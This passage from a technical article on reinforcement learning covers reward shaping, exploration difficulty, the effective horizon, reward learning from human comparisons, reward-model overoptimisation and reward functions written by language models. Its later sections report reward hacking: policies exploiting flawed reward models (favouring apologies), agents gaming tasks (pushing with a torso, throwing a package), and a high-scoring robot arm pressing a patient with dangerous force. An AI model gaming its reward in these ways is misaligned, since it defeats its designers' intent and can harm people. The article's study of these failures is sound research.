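S_remain is the number of states that the guess cannot rule out, A is the number of actions, and Ṽ_max is the highest guess. C depends on the environment and the guess, and it grows when the capped value of a bad action is only slightly below the value of the best one, because the agent then needs more tries to tell them apart. A comparable bound without shaping has H² in place of H × β × Ṽ_max and the total number of states in place of S_remain. If the agent can earn at most 1 in total per episode, Ṽ_max can be about 1, which removes almost a factor of H.

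One of the paper's examples is a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. An agent without a guess has to explore both halves. A good guess eliminates the half without the goal, so S_remain is half of S. The first term of the bound then falls by a factor of √2, so the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach a given average loss.

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grids, where they made the guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors. It learned faster than plain UCBVI. The speedup was large in a corridor that ran in both directions from the start and much smaller in one that ran only towards the goal, where there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate guesses did the most harm in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal, whereas in an open grid the agent could go around cells with bad guesses. The experiments support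 the theory, but a designer who has to invent a guess from scratch may not get within a known factor of the true value in every state.

The cap also removes some of the safety of potential-based shaping. If the room on the right contains the best route, worth 0.8, and the designer guesses 0.1 with β at 2, the estimate can never rise above 0.2. The agent will then avoid the best route however long it trains, whereas with a wrong potential it could still find that route later. Gupta and colleagues let the agent choose among several values of β during training. When the guesses were moderately accurate, this worked about as well as knowing β.

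### The trade-off and its exceptions

A sparse reward, given only for success, is often easy to specify, since the designer only has to recognise success, but the agent may search for an impractically long time. A dense reward is also given for progress, so the designer has to judge which situations are close to success. Correct judgements shorten the search, but wrong ones can lead the agent to circle, get stuck or overlook the solution. With potential-based shaping, a wrong judgement slows learning but doesn't change the goal. However, Gupta and colleagues report that practitioners rarely use it and mostly craft rewards by hand without this guarantee.

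The trade-off largely disappears when the designer's real objective is to minimize a cost that builds up at every step. If a robot should arrive as quickly as possible, a reward of −1 per second is both dense and correct. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, argue for using true costs, such as time or energy, in place of tuned rewards. They ran Q-learning on grids with obstacles, where each move had a fixed outcome and the same cost. In one typical grid, an agent that always followed its best estimate found the optimal value of the starting cell in 0.17 seconds of computing time, compared with 1.28 seconds for an agent that moved at random.

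Such a reward keeps the agent from repeating itself, but their results also show that it gives the agent little information about direction. On an open grid with a distant goal, an agent moving at random found the goal sooner than one following its best estimate. On the grid with the 0.17-second result, a program that first mapped everything and then calculated the shortest route was about 135 times faster than the best-estimate agent and used about 23 times fewer moves.

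Shaping is also unnecessary when little exploration is needed, as in the small Hungry Thirsty grid, though most of the experts still used it there. Some problems with enormous state spaces are easy too because they have a short effective horizon, meaning the agent can find the best action by searching only a few steps ahead and then playing at random.

The trade-off is severe when success requires many correct steps, partial success earns the same reward as failure, and nobody knows the right steps in advance. The password example is the extreme case, and ball-in-a-cup is closer to an ordinary engineering problem.

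### Hints that change during training

A designer might hope to avoid the trade-off by giving strong hints at the start, when the agent knows nothing, and withdrawing them later. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tested an early version of this approach on a simulated two-legged walker. They compared no shaping, fixed shaping and shaping that changed with the agent's experience, and varied the accuracy of the prior knowledge. They concluded that changing rewards could greatly improve learning in the right circumstances. Devidze's adaptive method also adjusts the reward to what the learner can currently do.

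Changing the hints weakens the guarantee, however. The terms in the sum cancelled because each state had the same potential when the agent entered it as when it left. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and the designer's program lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.99 × 5 for entering and loses only 3 for leaving, a net gain of about 2 without getting any closer to the goal. The sum still cancels if the program stores the potential on arrival and subtracts that value on departure.

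Keeping track of this is harder in modern systems because many algorithms store old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. If each stored step includes the hint that applied at the time, the agent trains on a mixture of rewards from different stages. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares twelve families of methods that change rewards during training, including ones based on novelty, human feedback and large pretrained models. It examines when the guarantees still hold with replay buffers, reward normalisation and value estimates that the learner builds from its own earlier estimates.

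Even when the potentials cancel correctly, changing the hints makes some of the agent's estimates out of date. If the hints change quickly, the agent has to keep relearning those estimates, but if they change slowly, it keeps following hints it no longer needs. How fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable is still an open question, according to the same paper.

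## Why does reinforcement learning succeed in some enormous state spaces?

The board game Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. In 2018, DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. The number of states alone therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning fails.

AlphaZero played about 140 million training games of Go against itself. At roughly 200 moves per game, that makes 28 billion positions. It also examined about 800 possible continuations before each move, which brings the total to at most 22 trillion, or about one in every 10¹⁵⁷ Go positions.

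### What narrowed the search in three famous games

AlphaZero's reward came directly from the rules: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward was sparse because it arrived only at the end of the game. But AlphaZero played against itself, so nearly every game had a winner and a loser, even when both sides were still playing almost at random. It therefore had a success to learn from in its first game, whereas an agent guessing the 20-character password from the earlier sections needs about a trillion attempts to reach its first success.

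It learned by repeating three steps:

1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the rules to try out promising continuations and chooses the move that holds up best.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that it better predicts both the search program's choices and the actual winner.

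The second step requires a perfect simulator. The rules of Go provide one, but a robot handling unfamiliar objects has nothing comparable.

AlphaZero mostly followed its current policy, with some randomness added to its choices, instead of exploring systematically as theory recommends. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that this works well in chess and Go, where it isn't clear what a principled exploration strategy would look like. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) observes more broadly that some of the exploration methods that are least efficient in simple problems produced the field's most impressive results.

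OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, needed more help from its engineers. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, and a team sees only part of the map. The engineers shaped the reward by hand, with 5 for a win, −1 for a death and small amounts for gains such as gold and destroyed towers. They also scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy, and allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. An earlier OpenAI bot for one-against-one games learned from wins and losses alone, but about ten times more slowly.

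DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned to imitate human players, which made it better than 84% of them. Reinforcement learning then made it better than 99.8%. In this phase it played in a group of agents, some of which trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

| | AlphaZero (Go) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
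| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss, plus hand-written hints | Win or loss, plus a bonus for following human strategies |
| Experience | About 140 million games | About 45,000 years of play | 971,000 human games, then 44 days of league play |
| What narrowed the search | Self-play, look-ahead with exact rules | Self-play, shaped rewards, scripts | Human games, league play |

All three programs could play far faster than humans, and the rules of each game already defined success. The programs for the two video games also needed knowledge supplied by designers or human players. These cases show that an agent can succeed without visiting most states, but not that it can succeed without guidance.

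### Learning about states the agent never visits

Function approximation replaces the agent's table of values with a formula that calculates a state's value from its features, and training adjusts the numbers in the formula. Suppose each of the 40 light switches from the earlier example adds a fixed amount to the return when it is on. The value of a state is then a constant plus the amounts for the switches that are on. These 41 numbers determine the values of all 1.1 trillion states, and an agent that knew the exact values of 41 suitable states could calculate the rest.

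Bellman, who named the curse of dimensionality, was already testing formulas for estimating the value of a state in the 1960s. A neural network goes further because it can also learn which features to use. AlphaZero's network could evaluate a new Go position because it had been trained on similar patterns of stones from earlier games.

But an agent never observes the exact value of a state under the best policy. It observes the return from its own play, which may be poor. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this can make the search exponentially long even when the formula is perfect. They gave the agent d features for every state and action, and assumed that the best possible return is exactly a weighted sum of those features. The agent only has to find d weights. Even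 so, in the worst case, any method that reliably finds a good action needs at least

min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) samples

H is the horizon, and Ω means "at least some constant times". The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the number of features or with the horizon, whichever gives the lower figure. This holds even if a simulator lets the agent try any action in any state.

The proof uses a problem with one good action among exponentially many. The actions' feature vectors are almost at right angles, so trying one action gives almost no information about the others. At the last step, the good action is very slightly better than the rest, and randomness in the rewards obscures the difference.

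Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that the problem remains even when the best action is clearly better, if the agent has to start every episode from the beginning. In their example, an ordinary action ends the useful part of the episode with a probability of at least one half. The agent learns which action is special only if it happens to choose that action or if the useful part lasts until the final step. With a horizon of 40, the chance of it lasting that long is at most about one in 550 billion.

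With a simulator, the agent can solve this version of the problem by starting at the last step and finding the special action there. When the best action is clearly better than the others, a simulator can reduce an exponential search to a polynomial one. This is another reason to be careful about generalising from Go to robots.

Other assumptions make the search manageable. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in environments with no randomness, a learner with perfect linear features acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. Given a simulator, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the features can express the values of every policy, not just the best one. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi, 2025) examines the case in between, where the features can express the values of a limited set of policies. Finding a nearly optimal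 policy is still NP-hard for one natural set, so no fast algorithm can solve every such problem unless P = NP.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't imply that reinforcement learning will fail on an ordinary task. Their hardest cases have an enormous number of actions. Wang and colleagues' construction has only about 32 actions with 1,000 features, and it needs about 10,000 features to hide the special action among 10¹⁵ others.

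### What random play can reveal

Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset of 155 benchmark problems, and recorded every state in each, to find out what separates easy problems from hard ones in practice. The problems are 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of games with computer-generated levels) and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They have between a few dozen and tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Every action has a fixed outcome.

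With complete tables, the researchers could calculate the exact value of every action under the best policy and under one that always acts at random. They also trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each problem for five million steps. PPO adjusts a policy directly, a little at a time, and DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act optimally just by choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy. PPO was much more likely to succeed on these problems than on the others.

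| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore solved 77% of the first group and 29% of the second.

Random play can be a good guide because a correct choice can raise the average score even when the choices after it are random. Suppose the login page still waits until all 20 characters are entered, but then reports how many were correct. With four options per character, a random guess at the last 19 gets 4.75 right on average. An attempt therefore averages 5.75 if its first character is correct and 4.75 if it is wrong. The agent can find the first character by trying each option repeatedly, filling in the rest at random, and comparing the average scores. It then keeps that character and moves on to the second.

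Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called GORP, for "Greedy Over Random Policy". For each step of the task, it works as follows:

1. Replay the actions already chosen for the earlier steps.
2. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Repeat this m times and average the returns.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average, and permanently choose its first action.

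On the password page that reports a score, k can be 1, and about 25 attempts per option, or 20 × 4 × 25 = 2,000 attempts in total, are enough for a better than even chance of getting the whole password right.

A larger k is necessary when an action leads to a high reward only if the agent chooses well afterward. Suppose a path on the left leads to a bridge, where one of four actions earns 10 and the others earn nothing, while a path on the right always earns 3. Under random play, the left path earns 2.5 on average, so GORP with k = 1 goes right. With k = 2, it tries the left path followed by each of the four actions, finds the one that earns 10, and goes left.

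The effective horizon combines the two costs, the depth of the search and the number of random attempts:

H = k + log_A(m)

H is the effective horizon, A is the number of actions, and T is the number of steps in an episode. GORP makes T decisions, and for each one it tries Aᵏ action sequences, running each sequence in m episodes. This takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total, which equals T² × Aᴴ. H is defined using the values of k and m that make it as small as possible while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

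H is about 1 + log₄(25) = 3.3 for the page that reports a score, and about 20 for the original page, which only accepts or rejects the whole password. The two pages have the same states and actions and differ only in their reward.

The property in the table doesn't guarantee success. On the original page, the correct first character has the highest value under random play, but that value is only about one in 275 billion. Some of PPO's 24 failures in the first group may have a similar cause.

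### How well the effective horizon predicts success

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with older measures of difficulty, including the S × A × T limit for systematic exploration. For problems that an algorithm solved, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of training steps. They also tested how often each measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

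| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO / DQN | Correct predictions, PPO / DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states (S × A × T) | 0.26 / 0.31 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 86% / 86% |

PPO solved 95 of the problems and DQN solved 117. Always predicting success would therefore be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, and knowing the number of states improves those predictions only a little.

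This is strong evidence against using the state count to predict whether these algorithms will succeed. It is weaker evidence about learners that explore systematically, because the S × A × T limit describes them, while PPO and DQN explore at random. The limit was also slightly closer than the effective horizon to the actual number of steps. For PPO, the limit was typically off by a factor of 20, compared with 31 for the effective horizon.

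The dataset is also limited to problems small enough to write out in full. The researchers dropped games with more than 100 million states and shortened most of the others. In most Atari games the agent made only two decisions per second, and Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, lasted only 15 steps. However, GORP remained competitive on longer tasks. In deterministic versions of seven full-length Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more.

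Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment, so nobody can do it for Go. Still, there are signs that random play is informative in Go too, because Go programs were using random playouts to judge positions before deep reinforcement learning. A designer has the same difficulty calculating the effective horizon for a new task, so the measure is better at explaining results than at forecasting them.

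The effective horizon can reflect a change in the reward, whereas a measure based on the state count predicts no change in training time. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 versions of the grid worlds with added potential-based rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The change in training time predicted from the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are moderate, and for DQN a simpler measure that ignores distant rewards did better, at 0.70.

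### Random outcomes and language models

GORP stores a fixed list of actions, so it fails when the same action can have different results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL, still collects experience by acting at random after the steps it has already learned. It then trains the network to predict the return from each state and action, so it can estimate values in states it has never seen.

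The researchers tested SQIRL on the same 155 problems, but with a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. In more than half of the problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best return. PPO solved 96 problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. The gap between SQIRL and GORP suggests how much generalisation matters when outcomes are random. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed, and it solved 85% of the problems that both of them solved. However, the researchers tuned k and m separately for each problem, so SQIRL's results look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use.

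He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that the random policy's values are always a sufficient guide when a language model solves a maths problem by adding one piece of text at a time and receives a reward only if the final answer is correct. The value of a piece of text under random play is the probability that a random continuation leads to a correct answer, which is above zero if any correct continuation exists. An agent that always chooses the highest value therefore never enters a dead end while a correct answer is still reachable.

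Their small test had 64 three-letter sequences, four of them correct. After any first letter, one random continuation in 16 succeeds, so the values are easy to estimate. In a real maths problem, random text would almost never produce a correct solution. The theorem guarantees that the values point the right way, but it doesn't limit how many attempts the agent needs to estimate them.

The practical version of the method starts from a pretrained language model, which already writes plausible solutions. On three maths competitions, it raised the single-attempt success rate by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods, and the rate of at least one success in 256 attempts by 16.8 points. These results support using the method to train language models, but they don't show that purely random exploration would work on such problems.

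*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the link between the random policy's values and success. It suggests that deep reinforcement learning roughly approximates a policy that chooses each action as if the untrained policy would choose the later ones. This works when the best action is the same whether random or skilled play follows it. Among small deterministic problems, this assumption often caused the most inconsistency in those with a large effective horizon.

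### Delay, hidden information and unstable training

An agent can also fail for reasons other than poor exploration, but a long delay between actions and rewards need not be a serious obstacle by itself. On the password page that reports a score, the reward arrives only after the last character, yet 25 attempts per option are enough. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar example in which moving every reward to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon unchanged.

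Delay adds noise, because the return also depends on everything the agent does in between. With 2,000 characters instead of 20, the random part of the score would vary ten times as much, and the agent would need about 100 times as many attempts to judge each option. That increase is large, but far smaller than in a search where the number of attempts quadruples with each extra character. To test whether delay is the problem, a designer can give the same rewards earlier without adding information. If learning speeds up sharply, the agent had difficulty assigning credit.

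Hidden information causes a different kind of failure. If the grid robot's observations don't show whether it is carrying the key, a memory of past observations helps but more exploration doesn't. The simplest way to test for this problem is to reveal the missing fact during training and see whether performance improves sharply.

Reinforcement learning has succeeded in Dota 2 and StarCraft II even though both games hide much of the map. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the systems that played them, used networks with memory. During training, the part of AlphaStar that estimated its chances of winning also received information about the opponent's side of the game, and DeepMind found that this improved the results.

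A neural network agent trained on its own changing experience may also find good behaviour and then fail to learn it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) separated this problem from poor exploration by comparing an agent's average performance with the best 5% of the episodes it had produced. If even the best episodes are poor, the agent hasn't explored well enough, but if they are much better than average, it has found good behaviour that it can't reliably repeat.

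Across several environments, the agent's best episodes scored two to three times as high as its learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy scored close to zero even though the agent had produced many higher-scoring episodes. The difference was small in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that standard algorithms already handle well.

Part of the gap between an agent's average and its best episodes may have other causes. An agent that reaches a reward by luck in one episode out of 20 has a low average and a high score in its top 5% of episodes, but it may not yet have enough successes to learn from. In a small version of the Atari game Breakout, much of the gap came from the random actions DQN takes to explore. Without them, the policy performed nearly as well as in its best episodes.

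Berseth also gave agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Their returns improved, so too little exploration had been limiting them. But the gap between their best episodes and their average performance widened, which suggests that they were finding good behaviour faster than they could learn it. Encouraging exploration worked less well in *POPE* (2026), where rewarding a small language model for more varied word choices made few additional hard reasoning problems solvable, and its output became increasingly random.

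## Can a reward function be learned from people or written by a language model?

Unlike Go, tasks such as tidying a kitchen or driving considerately have no rules that define success exactly. Experts who write rewards for such tasks by hand often get them wrong. Instead, a designer can demonstrate the task and have a program infer the reward. The designer can also compare the agent's attempts and fit a reward to those judgements, or ask a language model to write the reward as code.

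### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator is acting well according to some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that would explain the observed actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes this as inverting a model of how the demonstrator plans.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot from the earlier example and chooses the careful 80-second trip over the hurried 20-second trip with one spill. If each second subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the penalty for a spill must be more than 6, or the person would have hurried. A penalty of 7 fits this choice, and so does a penalty of 1,000. Now suppose a shortcut saves ten seconds but carries a 5% risk of a spill. The time saved adds 1 to the reward. The risk subtracts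 0.35 on average with the smaller penalty and 50 with the larger one, so the demonstration isn't enough to determine whether the robot should take the shortcut.

More demonstrations narrow the range of possible rewards, but some ambiguity always remains in a single environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward with the same value everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one, and that rescaling a reward doesn't change the behaviour it leads to. Potential-based shaping produces another large family of rewards with the same best policy.

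Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even knowing the optimal behaviour perfectly isn't enough to identify the reward. They proved that a program can recover the reward, up to a constant, from demonstrations in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Their proof assumes a demonstrator who usually but not always picks the better action, so how often they choose each action shows how much better it is. A second discount factor helps because a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that cancels out when γ is 0.9 no longer does when γ is 0.5. But people can't change their discount factor on request, so demonstrations in several environments are more practical.

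A common alternative is to add assumptions until only one reward fits, but the result is then only as good as the assumptions. The ambiguity can also be harmless. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a designer who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Penalties of 7 and 1,000 are interchangeable as long as the robot only has to choose between the two original trips. They are no longer interchangeable on a new route, where a reward should be more useful than a recording of the demonstrator.

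### Fitting the reward to comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs somebody who can perform the task. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train agents, with three processes running at the same time:

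1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. The predictions come from a neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip or calls a tie.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives every step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

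P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂ is 1 − P₁. Training minimises the loss

−Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂), summed over all comparisons

where μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and ½ for a tie, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. For example, totals of 3 and 2 give P₁ = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because otherwise a single slip between two very different clips would have too much influence.

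On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Most agents learned a good deal, but the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

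Human comparisons can also make the search easier. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives a reward. The human raters tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, so without knowing it they in effect shaped a denser reward. The agent trained on their preferences scored higher than a standard agent trained on the game's own points.

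The timing of the comparisons matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the Pong agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Early clips show only a beginner's play, so the reward model has to extrapolate to estimate the value of skilled play. New comparisons during training correct those estimates. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem but brings smaller gains each time.

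### How far can an agent optimise a learned reward?

An agent trained to maximise a learned reward learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highest, even when those scores are mistaken. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Limited optimisation against such a model may improve the answers, but further optimisation leads the agent to produce apologies because they raise its score.

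Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Their measure of optimisation was d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original. The gold score followed these formulas:

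- Choosing the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α represents the early gain and β the damage from optimising a flawed proxy. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the first formula peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

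Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same variance. Average true quality then rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it never falls. For true quality to fall, the errors must be larger or more systematic among the answers with the highest scores, as can happen when a reward model scores apologies too highly.

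Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger policy didn't lead to more exploitation of the proxy, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks often did worse on the intended goal, but they trained agents on flawed rewards written by hand, whereas this experiment started from pretrained language models and compared only two sizes.

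Four years later, the pattern still holds, and there is now a formula for how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original policy adds no real quality and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers tested the formula's dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels contained no noise. In the formula's simplest form, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing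 returns.

Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. They name human preferences and real policy training as the next things to test. Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't specific to this setup. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where reinforcement learning used written marking criteria as the reward, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%. *CriticHack* (2026) found that optimising a learned visual reward for robots could increase both successes and cases where the robot handled the wrong object.

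*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) lists, among the remedies that can reduce over-optimisation, combining several reward models and limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising movement away from the original policy worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. To stop at the right moment, a designer needs some measure of quality other than the reward model.

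### A language model that writes the reward

A reward model is a neural network, so a designer who finds a fault in it can't simply edit the faulty line. A reward written as code is easier to inspect and repair. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial-and-error cycle that human designers follow:

1. Propose: a language model, GPT-4, reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions.
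2. Train: a standard algorithm trains an agent on each one.
3. Evaluate: a program scores every agent by the task metric, which the user has to supply.
4. Revise: the language model receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

A search of five rounds trains 80 agents, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The record of each part of the reward matters because the language model can't tell from a single score why a reward failed. If the penalty for fast rotation stays flat throughout training, for example, the model can rescale or replace it. Without this record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

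Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written rewards that came with the simulators on 83% of 29 robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The training settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards, but Eureka could pick its winner from dozens of trained agents using the same metric that decided the final comparison. Its rewards often had little in common with the human ones, but it did even better when it started from a human reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which fits the results from Hungry Thirsty.

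The Eureka paper also tried replacing the metric with written comments from a person who watched a humanoid robot learn to run. Twenty people then compared videos of this robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's original reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran more slowly, so the original metric had left out something that viewers could see.

Liu and colleagues later found that performance can swing between rounds of the search when the language model keeps rewriting the whole reward. Their system stores useful parts of earlier rewards and returns to the previous set when a round goes badly. On 17 tasks, it outperformed earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

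### Replacing the score with a judge

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) introduced the Reward Design Agent, which searches for a reward function without any benchmark score. A model that can interpret images splits the instruction into subtasks and analyzes videos of each trained agent. It scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The reward function with the highest average score goes into the next round, where the model revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

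In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a box and push it to a target. An early agent succeeded by leaning on the box with its torso. The language model detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the subtask to require both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the agent got none of that reward unless both hands touched the box.

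Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka and with the benchmarks' handwritten dense rewards. They used each benchmark's own measure of success, and had another model, GPT-4.1, rate alignment, which is how well the videos match the instruction.

| Source of the reward | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment / success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment / success |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
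| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

Eureka got the package to its target about as well, but sometimes by having the robot throw it. Watching videos seems to account for most of the difference. In a test on two tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. But a model also produces the alignment ratings, so the search and the final evaluation may miss some of the same faults.

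### Which parts of the search matter?

New versions of this loop appear often, but they are hard to compare because they usually use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 agents, in five rounds of eight, except with a method called CARD, which used about a tenth as much training.

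REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards and combines good ones, performed best overall. It fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where the Reward Design Agent did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. The researchers then tested 30 separate design choices from these systems and from their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each agent by the version that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version
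- summarising the feedback before the language model receives it
- using task success to rank the candidates
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

With 95% confidence intervals, about one in 40 useless choices would look helpful by luck. That is less than one of the 30 choices tested, so most of the four that looked helpful probably do help. The tests covered nine tasks and one family of language models, so a choice that showed no clear benefit might still help elsewhere.

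The researchers also built a simple recipe by adding five choices to the Reward Design Agent, including using the best version of each agent, having the language model explain its design before writing code, and giving the judge numerical data about the robot as well as images. One version of the recipe ranks candidates by the simulator's built-in reward, and the other by the model's judgement. The two versions came first and second overall, even after the researchers removed the tasks they had used for development. The second version uses no benchmark scores during its search, but the researchers had used them to choose among 24 configurations, so they still needed a trusted measure to find out which recipe worked.

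Over five rounds, the generated rewards mostly didn't move closer to the simulators' own rewards, and closeness didn't predict performance. This result bears on inverse reinforcement learning because very different rewards can train equally successful agents, so a designer who wants a good policy may not need to find the one "true" reward.

### What a high score can hide

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings of 257 clips by two of its authors, who judged how fully each agent completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Of the 67 clips of humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl, nine scored above 75% on the simulator's original reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One agent scored well on the original reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than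 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

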